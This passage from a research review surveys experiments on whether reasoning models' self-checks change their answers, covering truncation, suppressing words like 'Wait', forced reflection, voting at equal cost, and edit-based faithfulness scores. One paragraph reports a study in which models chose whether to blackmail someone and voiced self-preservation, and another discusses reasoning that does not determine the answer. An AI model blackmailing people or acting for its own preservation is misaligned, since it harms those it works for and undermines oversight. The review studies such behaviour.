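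Late detections could explain why the stopped model was more accurate than its first answers on Olympiad Bench and Math500. Another possible reason is notation. The model writes its answer again after the thinking section closes, and the grader may accept a tidier version of an expression it would have rejected.

The classifier recovered 0.9 of the 3.8 points but reduced the token saving. It helped most on AIME 2024, Math500 and Olympiad Bench, and slightly lowered accuracy on AMC. Adjusting the thresholds of both small models gives results ranging from a 12.0% token saving with a loss of one point to a 40.7% saving with a loss of 8.1 points.

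Kang and colleagues also cut DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B traces when preparing data for a training experiment. They cut at a candidate answer, anywhere from the first to the sixth, closed the thinking section and had the same model finish the response. The final answer differed from the candidate at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of traces.

That low flip rate suggests that closing the thinking section right after a stated answer does not by itself change the answer. It does not show how often checks correct wrong answers in other traces, because Kang and colleagues kept only traces that ended with the right answer and stated it more than six times. This selection probably also excluded most traces in which the model wavered, so few errors were left for a check to correct.

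### Blocking the words that begin a check

Truncation removes all the later reasoning along with the check. A less drastic intervention lets the model continue but makes it harder to start checking. Huang, Lin and colleagues blocked words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" when the model already seemed certain of its answer (*Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, AAAI 2026).

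At each paragraph break, their method copies the trace so far, adds a "Final Answer" cue, and has the model write a tentative answer on the side. It then computes a certainty score

C = 1 − H / log V

where H is the average entropy of the tokens in the tentative answer (a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens) and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Until the next paragraph break, the method blocks the listed words with probability

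p = max(0, (C − 0.9) / 0.1)

so it never intervenes when certainty is 0.9 or lower. In one printed example, certainty reached 0.926, which gives p = 0.26. The problem asked for the eighth term of a geometric sequence. Without the intervention, the model found the right answer, 243/625, then wrote "Wait a second" and recalculated it. With the intervention, it found the same answer and stopped.

Across seven models, the method shortened outputs by 18.5% to 41.9%, while accuracy averaged over four problem sets changed by between −3.0 and +3.0 points. Results on individual problem sets varied more. Qwen3-32B lost 7.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, and a distilled Llama model gained 10.1 on AIME 2024, although that gain amounts to nine more correct answers in 90 attempts.

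Huang and colleagues also blocked the words regardless of certainty, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, with three attempts at each.

| Blocking | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 25% of the time | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 50% of the time | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| Always | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Depending on certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

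Always blocking the words reduced the number of correct attempts by 13 out of 120, so some of the text after "Wait" or "But" does change answers. Blocking them only when the model was certain did not measurably reduce accuracy (the 0.8-point gain is a single attempt), and it saved almost as many tokens as blocking them half the time. The text after these words therefore seems to matter mainly when the model is uncertain.

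The 10.8-point loss from constant blocking probably overstates the value of checks, because the blocked words "But" and "Alternatively" also introduce changes of approach before the model has any answer. Kang and colleagues found that reflections after the first answer added only 2.9 points for this model, though on other problems. However, a model with these words blocked can still write "Let me verify", so the intervention does not remove every check.

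Blocking words can also work where the usual truncation procedure fails. QwQ-32B often continues to reflect after the marker that ends its thinking section, so a truncation test that relied on the marker would not remove its checks. When Huang and colleagues prompted the model to skip that section, its outputs became 4% longer on average.

### Taking the question away

In *The First Impression Problem* (ICLR 2026), Dang, Li and colleagues waited until DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first gave an answer in its reasoning, then deleted the question from the prompt. They let the model continue from its own working, so it could still check its answer. This shortened the text after the first answer by 31% to 53%, depending on the problem set.

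| Problem set | Accuracy with question | Accuracy after removal | Reduction in text after first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

The removed text contributed little to accuracy. The gains on AIME were only one problem out of 30 in 2024 and three in 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvements mostly to traces in which the model had previously got stuck repeating itself.

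Their explanation is that a model forms a guess as soon as it receives a question, usually without stating it. If its reasoning then leads to a different answer, the conflict triggers reflection, even when the reasoning is right. For the divisibility question, the guess might be 53, the sum of the two counts. If the model then correctly worked out 47, the conflict could trigger the loop in version A.

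To estimate the hidden guess, Dang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question. On AIME 2024, the majority guess was right on at most 3.3% of problems for any of the three models. They then ranked the questions by how far the guesses were from the answer the model reached by reasoning. Traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half with the larger gap than for the other half.

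That is only a correlation, and harder questions might produce both worse guesses and longer traces. So Dang and colleagues changed the guesses directly, by fine-tuning the model on statements about particular letter-counting questions. Training on wrong statements about questions where the guess had been close lengthened the output to 455 tokens, from 355 for a model trained on unrelated wrong statements. Training on right statements about questions where the guess had been far off shortened it to 412 tokens, from 601 for a model trained on unrelated right statements.

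This is good evidence that a conflicting guess makes a model write more, at least on letter counting with one 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the question is a less precise test because it takes away more than the guess. The model also can't reread the question to see whether it misunderstood it, which is one of the more useful parts of checking.

### Why researchers mostly use open-weight models

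All the experiments on reasoning models need access to the reasoning text. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes the basic operation as giving the model the question and the first part of its trace, closing the reasoning, and asking for the answer. The experimenter must therefore be able to read the original reasoning and put part of it back as if the model had just written it. Companies that sell closed models generally show users a summary of the reasoning or nothing, and do not let outsiders write into the thinking section. Blocking words requires even more access, because the experimenter has to change the model's probabilities for the next token.

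A developer can run these tests on its own models. Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Anthropic, did this. Outside researchers mostly use models with downloadable weights, so there is much less evidence on how checks affect the strongest closed models.

Truncation studies also provide little evidence about checks that use tools. Scalena and colleagues say they did not test tool-using tasks, and Kang, Huang and Dang tested models that reasoned only in text, without the code run that versions A and B contain. Coding agents are easier to test in one respect, because an experimenter can score their files at any step, as Cim, Topcu and Kandemir did, without making the model answer early or seeing its reasoning.

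## Forcing checks the model did not make

Researchers can also do the opposite of truncation by adding a check that the model did not make and measuring whether the answer changes. They usually append a word such as "Wait" where the model was about to stop, or send a second message asking it to review its answer. If the model in version B of the divisibility example had stopped at 53 without running its loop, the test would be whether "Wait" led it to 47. In version A, the model already has 47, so adding "Wait" could only leave the answer unchanged or make it wrong.

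### Restarting a finished answer

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, restarted a reasoning model several times on problems from AIME 2025. Each round had four steps:

1. The model gives a final answer.
2. The experimenters reopen its thinking section with the word "Wait", and the model continues for up to 100 tokens (1,000 in a second version).
3. They add the cue "Summing up, final answer" and sample 20 answers from the resulting text.
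4. They record the share of the 20 that are right, which is the pass rate for that round.

Some pass rates rose from below 0.05 (none of the 20 samples was right) to nearly 1.0 within a few rounds, while others fell or stayed the same. The paper plots the individual traces but does not count how many had each outcome, so the experiment shows that a forced reflection can change the answer but not how often it does.

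The jumps are also less impressive than they look. Zero right answers out of 20 is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 14%, so the model may have been able to solve some of these problems from the start. Once a reflection contains the right answer, all 20 samples continue from that text, which pushes the pass rate close to 1. A fresh attempt that happened to find the right answer would produce the same jump. Wolf and colleagues note that the model may also reason more after "Wait", which seems especially likely when it has 1,000 tokens.

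Other researchers have applied the same idea to whole benchmarks with budget forcing, appending "Wait" whenever the model tries to finish until it has used a set number of tokens. The results are mostly poor. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that budget forcing almost always lowered the accuracy of distilled R1 models, even though their average reasoning length grew from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, because the extra text often overwrote useful partial work. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found little change for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and some loss of accuracy for a 70-billion one. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved modestly on mathematics but did worse on a set of science questions, and its answer rarely changed after the first few restarts.

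How much forcing helps depends on the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* found that extra tokens stopped helping at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on the hardest, and that going beyond 12,000 lowered accuracy overall. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes forcing one more attempt from three small models. All three improved by 1.2 to 5.3 percentage points on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but two got worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model can check a Countdown answer by doing the arithmetic, which may explain the difference, although some of the gains came from breaking the model out of repetitive loops.

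### When a second look beats a second attempt

Wolf and colleagues also model mathematically when reflection should beat starting again. They treat a solution as a sequence of n steps. If the model takes a right step with probability at most p each time, a whole attempt succeeds with probability at most p^n. With p = 0.8, that limit is about 1.2% for 20 steps, or one success in 87 fresh attempts, and about one in 7,500 for 40 steps.

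In their model, a reflection helps by marking one step of a failed attempt as the mistake. Each mark makes the model less likely to take that step again from the same point:

new score = original score − η × (number of times reflections have marked the step)

The score is a logit, so each mark multiplies the relative odds of the step by e^(−η). If the marked step is the earliest mistake, one mark counts against every solution that continues from it, which is far more efficient than rejecting those solutions one at a time. The main theorem says that the model then finds a right solution, with probability at least 1 − δ, within a number of attempts that grows roughly as

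n·W·m + (n·W / (q·η))·log(1/γ) + (1/q²)·log(1/δ)

Here W is the largest number of possible next steps, q is the chance that a reflection finds the earliest mistake after the model has made it m times, and γ is the lowest probability the model gives to continuing correctly from a correct point. Importantly, n only multiplies the other terms, while the number of fresh attempts grows exponentially with n.

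The advantage disappears if reflections find only late mistakes. If they mark no mistakes in the first half of a solution until they have eliminated every wrong step in the second, the chance of a right first step stays at its original value for up to 2^(n/2) rounds. The model keeps rewriting the endings of solutions that went wrong at the beginning. In version B of the divisibility example, a check that adds 33 and 20 again will confirm 53 every time, because the mistake was to add the two counts without allowing for the overlap. A reflection that praises a wrong step, and so raises its odds, strictly lowers the chance of success.

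It is less clear whether real models meet these conditions. Wolf and colleagues asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find the earliest planted error in chains of arithmetic and in solved equations. It sometimes identified the exact step and sometimes a later one. Another assumption is that a model never returns to an approach it has already rejected, but distilled R1 models often do. With ordinary random sampling, such loops appeared in 48% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed AIME 2025 traces, 38% of the 7-billion model's and 28% of the 14-billion model's.

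### Errors planted in the model's own words

When a forced check changes nothing, the experimenter often cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge to find the mistake or never looked for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and then letting the model continue. In one example, the error was giving the answer to 1 + 1 as 3. The model corrected the 3 when it was in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when the 3 was in its own turn.

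Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers the right answer from 80% of the user's errors but from 20% of errors presented as its own has a blind spot of 75%. The test problems were 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes, and 448 flawed solutions that language models had written themselves. Across 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

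Appending "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets, alongside that of the matching reasoning model, which for Qwen3 is the same model with thinking mode on.

| Model | No prompt | With "Wait" | Matching reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
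| phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.117 | 0.868 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 |

The single word "Wait" brought DeepSeek-V3 almost level with DeepSeek-R1, which is strong evidence that these models can often correct errors they would otherwise ignore. But every trace in the benchmark begins with a mistake, so first-answer accuracy, *a* in the earlier notation for net gain, is zero. The test can therefore measure *c*, the rate at which wrong answers become right, but not *h*, the rate at which right answers become wrong. This makes the results weak evidence of how "Wait" would affect a model's ordinary answers, most of which may be right, and the budget-forcing results give reason to doubt that it would improve them.

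Later work suggests that planted errors are also unusually easy to catch. Tsui added a test on mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these mistakes as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The 14 models had averaged 88% on word problems with planted errors that were also presented as the user's. The two results come from different models and problems, and errors that a model has already missed are bound to be harder for it. Still, the 64.5% is best read as a result about planted errors, as Tsui acknowledges.

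Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested the role label more directly. They left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning, asked the model to audit its work, and in some conditions repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool response or a stored memory. Repeating the claim under an outside label raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 experiments. Starting the user message with "Wait" had no consistent additional effect. Final answers did not improve, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. Counting explicit corrections would therefore overstate the intervention's effect on final answers.

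Training on planted errors seems to transfer poorly, as *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports. Tsui reduced the blind spot by 76% with 5,306 training examples, but these came from reasoning models' traces, which contain corrections the models made themselves.

### Asking a model to review its answer

The most direct way to force a check is to ask for one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *MatSciBench*, a benchmark of college-level materials science problems. They had five models without extended reasoning answer each question, list the problems in their answer, and then revise it. The review turned 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. Four of the five models scored lower with the review than with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

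Of the answers that got worse, 69.6% got worse because the model found fault with a correct solution. Needless changes to rounding or precision caused another 8.7%, new calculation errors 6.9%, and confused knowledge 6.0%. Successful reviews usually caught a wrong formula (28.6%), a calculation error (25.1%) or a conceptual error (24.2%). For most wrong answers that stayed wrong, the model repeated its original answer.

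The loss was largest on easy problems, at 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones, because easy problems had the most right first answers to lose. The published accuracies imply that about 67% of first answers were right, so the review made about 10% of the right answers wrong and corrected about 14% of the wrong ones. By the formula for net gain, a review with those rates raises accuracy only if fewer than about 58% of first answers are right.

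Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the two rates depend heavily on the task. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. The other tasks in the table are BBEH, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. All figures are percentages of questions, averaged over the five models from the published results.

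| Task | First answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 69.3 | 18.1 | 0.6 |
| BBEH, open answers | 40.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 45.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 16.9 | 12.2 | 8.2 |

On SAT, the review corrected more than half of the wrong answers and made about 1% of the right answers wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, it made nearly half of the right answers wrong, but accuracy still rose because so few of the first answers were right.

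Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily a solver could verify answers in each BBEH subtask. Subtasks rated easier to verify gained more from review (rank correlation 0.65). In Codenames, a word game with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored worse. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so its revisions could hardly have depended on how good the first clue was.

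A reviewed answer takes several times as much text as a first answer, but Stav and colleagues measured these gains only against the first answer, without a comparison that used a similar amount of text.

### What else the same tokens could buy

A model can use extra text to improve its accuracy without checking anything. The simplest way is to sample several independent solutions and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If a model usually gets the divisibility question right but sometimes fails to account for the overlap, a vote over eight attempts will usually return 47. A check is therefore worth using only if it improves accuracy more than a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

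*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested seven methods against this standard, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and Math500. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions and calculated the accuracy of a vote over one, two, three or more of them, which gave a curve of accuracy against tokens. Mirzaei then compared each method with the point on the curve that used the same number of tokens, counting every token used for critiques and retries.

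The clearest case is Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its answer three times, using roughly five to six times as many tokens as a single solution.

| Model and problems | One solution | After Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, Math500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, Math500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
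| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, Math500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six settings, three rounds of criticism gave exactly the same accuracy as a single solution. The vote was 2.4 to 6.3 points more accurate than the single solution for the same number of tokens.

Mirzaei made 36 comparisons across all methods and settings. No method reliably beat the vote in any of them, and in ten the method did reliably worse after a correction for testing several methods in each setting. All ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. Only two of the ten remain significant under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons, and with 150 questions the experiment can miss true differences of less than about five points. When Mirzaei kept only the questions for which every method produced a readable answer, methods significantly beat the vote in two comparisons.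 That subset leaves out the questions with the longest solutions, so it is not obviously the better test.

Another experiment in the paper holds the samples fixed. The model wrote eight solutions, and the final answer was either the one it judged best or the one that won a vote count. Voting scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models and 1.3 to 2.0 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the difference was within the margin of error. The gap narrowed because the larger model agreed with the majority more often. When its choice differed from the majority answer and exactly one of them was right, the model was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on Math500.

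Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion with five open models of about 20 billion parameters or more. They compared 3, 6 or 9 independent attempts with the same number of sequential attempts, in which the model could read its earlier work. Sequential attempts did better in 43 of 45 configurations. In the most extreme case, they raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 from 30.0% to 76.7%.

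The models' larger size could matter, but the design probably explains much of the result. Each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and hard competition problems often need more. An independent attempt that runs out of space adds nothing useful to the vote, while a sequential one can pass its unfinished work to the next. On GPQA-Diamond, the sequential advantage was under five points for most configurations. If a sequence wins by finishing a first solution, that is little evidence about whether checking a finished one is worthwhile.

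No experiment here tests the strongest current models at equal cost, so the vote's advantage over self-review is established only for small ones.

### Why a forced check differs from a self-chosen one

A model's own checks seem to matter mainly when it is uncertain, as Huang and colleagues' word-blocking test suggested. A forced check happens however certain the model is, so it is often applied to an answer that is already right, and the instruction to check may suggest that something is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to list problems, the models listed some even where there were none.

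*Reasoning Cache* attributes the weak results of repeated "Wait" prompts partly to models rarely seeing a finished answer followed by a command to continue. Models can also correct errors without being asked to look for them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), they fixed an error planted in their reasoning in 27% of continuations.

Mirzaei ran both kinds of check on the same models. In Reflexion, one of the seven methods, the model is prompted after each attempt to say whether its answer is right, and it retries only if it says no. Qwen2.5-1.5B approved its first answer on all 300 questions, so it never reflected, and its respectable score came from a single solution. The 3-billion-parameter model approved its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of Math500 questions.

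A forced version, which always retried three times, scored 0.7 to 2.7 points lower than the original in all four settings. The difference is only one to four questions out of 150, which is weak evidence that forcing does harm. The comparison is better evidence that the two versions test different things, since on the smallest model the forced version consisted entirely of checks that the original never made. Mirzaei recommends that papers on such methods report how often the model's own check leads to a retry, because final accuracy does not show this.

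## Editing the text of a reasoning step

An experimenter can also edit the content of a check instead of removing or adding one. Suppose the model in version A of the divisibility example had checked its answer in words, with the sentence "Counting them one by one also gives 47". As with the code run, deleting the sentence would show only whether this answer depended on it, while changing its 47 to 46 gives the model a reason to change its answer. The edited trace also has the same length and, apart from the number, the same wording as the original, and any later sentence that mentions the check still has something to refer to.

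### Necessity and sufficiency

If the model still answers 47, the edit has shown that the model did not need the check while the rest of the trace was intact, so the check was not necessary. It may still be sufficient, meaning that it can lead the model to the answer when the rest of the trace is damaged. To test this, the experimenter changes the earlier calculation, for instance to 35 + 21 − 4 = 49, leaves the check alone, and sees whether the model still answers 47.

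A check of a correct answer will usually fail the necessity test because there was no error to fix. It may still pass the sufficiency test, which is closer to what people want from a check because it tests whether the check can correct the answer when the earlier work is wrong.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses these terms differently. It calls a whole chain of reasoning sufficient if the chain produces the right answer. It calls a step necessary if the answer becomes wrong when a corrupted version replaces the step and the later steps are free to adapt. This test does not corrupt the earlier steps, so it would miss a check that matters only when they are wrong.

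### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combined both tests into one number for each step. They treat every sentence as a step and proceed as follows:

1. Keep the trace up to and including the tested sentence, and discard the rest.
2. Add the cue "The final result is" and record the probability that the model gives its reference answer, which is the answer it gives after the full trace with the same cue.
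3. Alter the sentence by adding a random offset of between −3 and 3 (never 0) to its numbers. If it contains no numbers, delete it.
4. Apply the same kind of offset to the numbers in all the earlier sentences, which Zhao and colleagues call the context.
5. Record the probability for all four combinations of intact or damaged context and original or altered sentence.

The score is half the sum of two absolute differences:

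score = ½ × ( |P(intact context, original step) − P(intact context, altered step)| + |P(damaged context, original step) − P(damaged context, altered step)| )

The first difference measures necessity and the second measures sufficiency. Here are invented probabilities for the worded check in version A:

| | Original check | Altered check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
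| Context damaged | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score is ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. A necessity test alone would have given a difference of 0.01, and the check would have counted as decorative, meaning that altering it barely changes the probability of the final answer. If the second difference had been zero, the score would have been 0.005, the highest value that Zhao and colleagues count as decorative.

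The score measures how much a step influences the final answer, not whether the step is useful. It is calculated relative to the model's own final answer, which may be wrong, and it uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a step raised or lowered the probability of that answer. A check that replaced a correct 47 with 46 could score as high as one that fixed an error.

On MATH, the set of competition problems from which Math500 comes, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Larger models generally wrote a smaller share of decorative steps, although the largest model's share was not the smallest.

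On AIME problems, steps by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Influential and decorative steps alternated within the same trace, though later steps tended to score higher.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the low-scoring steps by type, using cue words such as "check", "verify" and "substitute" to identify verification. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were verification steps. This breakdown does not show whether checks are more likely to be decorative than other steps. Calculations probably make up most of a mathematics trace, so they would also make up most of the low-scoring steps even if every type were equally likely to score low.

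In one example, the model had found that the side of an octagon was about 4.142 inches. It then wrote "Wait", recalculated with more decimal places and got the same result. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005.

Another example shows how a low score can result from the test itself. Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in cot x by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether the context was intact or damaged. But the sentence before the check already stated the answer, and the offsets could not change it because "cot x" contains no number. The answer was still available in the damaged context, so the sufficiency test did not make the model depend on the check.

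Early steps can score low for a different reason. Suppose the tested sentence in version A is "There are 33 multiples of 3". A model that must answer at that point may be unlikely to say 47 whether the sentence contains 33 or 34, so the score would be near zero even though the later sum depends on that number. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to early answering in general. This problem may partly explain why later steps scored higher, and some steps counted as decorative were probably ones the model needed.

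### Removing the low-scoring steps

Scoring one step at a time can also overstate how much of a trace is dispensable. If a trace contains two checks, altering only one may leave the answer unchanged because the other remains, while removing both might change it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by ranking the steps of each trace by score, deleting a percentage of them and giving the model the rest. Deleting the lowest-scoring half largely preserved the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The model could therefore do without many low-scoring steps at once, not just one at a time. The result is less impressive if the remaining steps include the sentence that states the answer, which is likely because later steps tend to score higher.

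Fine-tuning is a harder test, because the model has to write the shorter solution itself. After fine-tuning on 300 traces with half their steps removed, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is a reduction of one third, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as 66%. On GSM8K, which the training did not include, the model used 279 tokens instead of 349, and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

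In one study, adding a vector to the model's internal activations during a check corrected the answer in up to about 51% of the cases where the model had ignored its own correct check and answered wrongly.

### Freezing the later text or regenerating it

Zhao and colleagues discard everything after the tested step. Others freeze the later text, keeping it exactly as the model first wrote it, or regenerate it by letting the model continue from the altered step. Suppose the sentence after the check in version A is "Both methods agree, so the answer is 47", and the experimenter has changed the check's result to 46.

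| Text after the altered check | What the test measures | Why the answer might still be 47 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The check's effect on an immediate answer | The model ignored the check or trusted its first calculation |
| Frozen | The check's direct effect, apart from anything it led the model to write | The next sentence still contains 47 |
| Regenerated | The check's total effect, including its effect on later reasoning | The model ignored the 46, noticed and rejected it, or did the check again correctly |

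Freezing the later text tends to make individual steps look unimportant, because that text already contains their consequences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting one step while leaving the rest intact rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the reasoning. In a test described in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, researchers replaced the text of steps written after the model had apparently settled on an answer, and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which was not a significant change.

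The main exception is the text that states the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to GSM8K problems, gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the line stating the final answer before the corruption, but kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

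Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost always adopted the wrong answer, while the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so in 30% of cases and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in about 1%. In a frozen test on a small model, a check may therefore look influential because it restates the answer, even if the model doesn't use the reasoning in the check.

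Bogdan and colleagues compared immediate answers with regenerated reasoning on the same 20 traces. These were one right and one wrong solution by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to each of ten MATH problems. To regenerate the reasoning, they had the model continue 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. They compared the final answers from the two sets, keeping from the first set only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning.

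Calculations had the most influence on immediate answers. When the model regenerated its reasoning, the most influential sentences were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking. A likely reason is that the plan determines the calculation. If an experimenter removes a calculation but keeps the plan, the model will often redo it. The type of step that seems to matter therefore depends partly on the test.

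This comparison provides little evidence about checks on a finished answer, because Bogdan and colleagues excluded all sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

Models tend to restate a deleted idea later in the trace, which can hide a step's effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by regenerating the rest of the trace until the idea no longer appears anywhere in it. The paper calls the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience. In a scenario where models chose whether to blackmail someone, planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them had a large effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect. The same method could test the effect of a verification step that a model tends to repeat.

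### Continuing from a planted error

Regeneration also gives the model a chance to correct the edit, so an unchanged answer may mean that a later check worked. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, interprets unchanged answers as a failure. The method replaces the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and has the agent write everything that follows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rates the similarity between the new answer and the original from 0 to 1. If the answers are nearly identical despite a strong contradiction, the run counts as a violation.

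The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for scientific questions and 20% for mathematics. In one run, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change, and it still gave essentially its original answer. Khanzadeh calls this "reasoning theater", in which the written steps do not determine the answer. Khanzadeh also reports that agents often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to their original view. For a user, that is a successful correction, but the violation rate does not distinguish it from a run in which the agent ignored the false step.

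The size of the experiment is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes 500 questions but bases the overall violation rate of 76.7% on 30 traces. Rates of 92% and 96% in two separate categories would require at least 35 traces in total, so the category figures must come from a larger sample or contain a mistake.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports an experiment on questions that a model had answered correctly. The experimenters altered one reasoning step, cut the trace after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

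| Problems | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

For the first two models, edits changed more answers on problems that the model found harder. On BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic, altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations, and the size of the change made little difference. The rate for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole is probably too high, because two people who read a random sample put it at 24%, while the automatic labels for the same sample gave 44%. The readers' 24% was still higher than their rates of 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

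The share of decorative steps measured on MATH is unlikely to be a fixed property of a model, since the same model may depend more on its written steps when problems are harder.

The error led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of continuations when it came a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and in 22.5% when it came three quarters of the way through. Checks tend to come late, so altering a check will probably change fewer answers than altering an early step.

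The DeepSeek model, which was trained on a reasoning model's traces, followed far fewer errors. However, the experimenters edited the solution it wrote after its thinking section, so the low rates may not apply to errors in the thinking itself.

It is much harder to determine whether a model that reached the right answer ignored the error or corrected it. The experimenters gave a judge model four sets of instructions, and the share of these cases in which it labelled the error as silently ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. The finding that models corrected a planted error in 27% of continuations came from one of these sets, which the human readers thought overcounted corrections.

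Models may respond more consistently to an edit that resembles a check. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a false restatement of the answer options into the reasoning of six open models. One version moved every option to the next letter. They counted a model as consistent if it accepted the change and shifted its answer by one letter, or if it explicitly rejected the change and kept its original answer.

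On GPQA-Diamond, QwQ-32B was consistent in 40% of cases when the false statement was an ordinary next step and in 69% when it was worded as backtracking. Most of the other comparisons showed a gap in the same direction. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models sometimes skip over an ordinary step and continue as they had planned. The gap is some evidence that models do not treat language such as "let me check the options again" as filler. It does not show that such language makes them more accurate, because a model that accepted the false options also counted as consistent.

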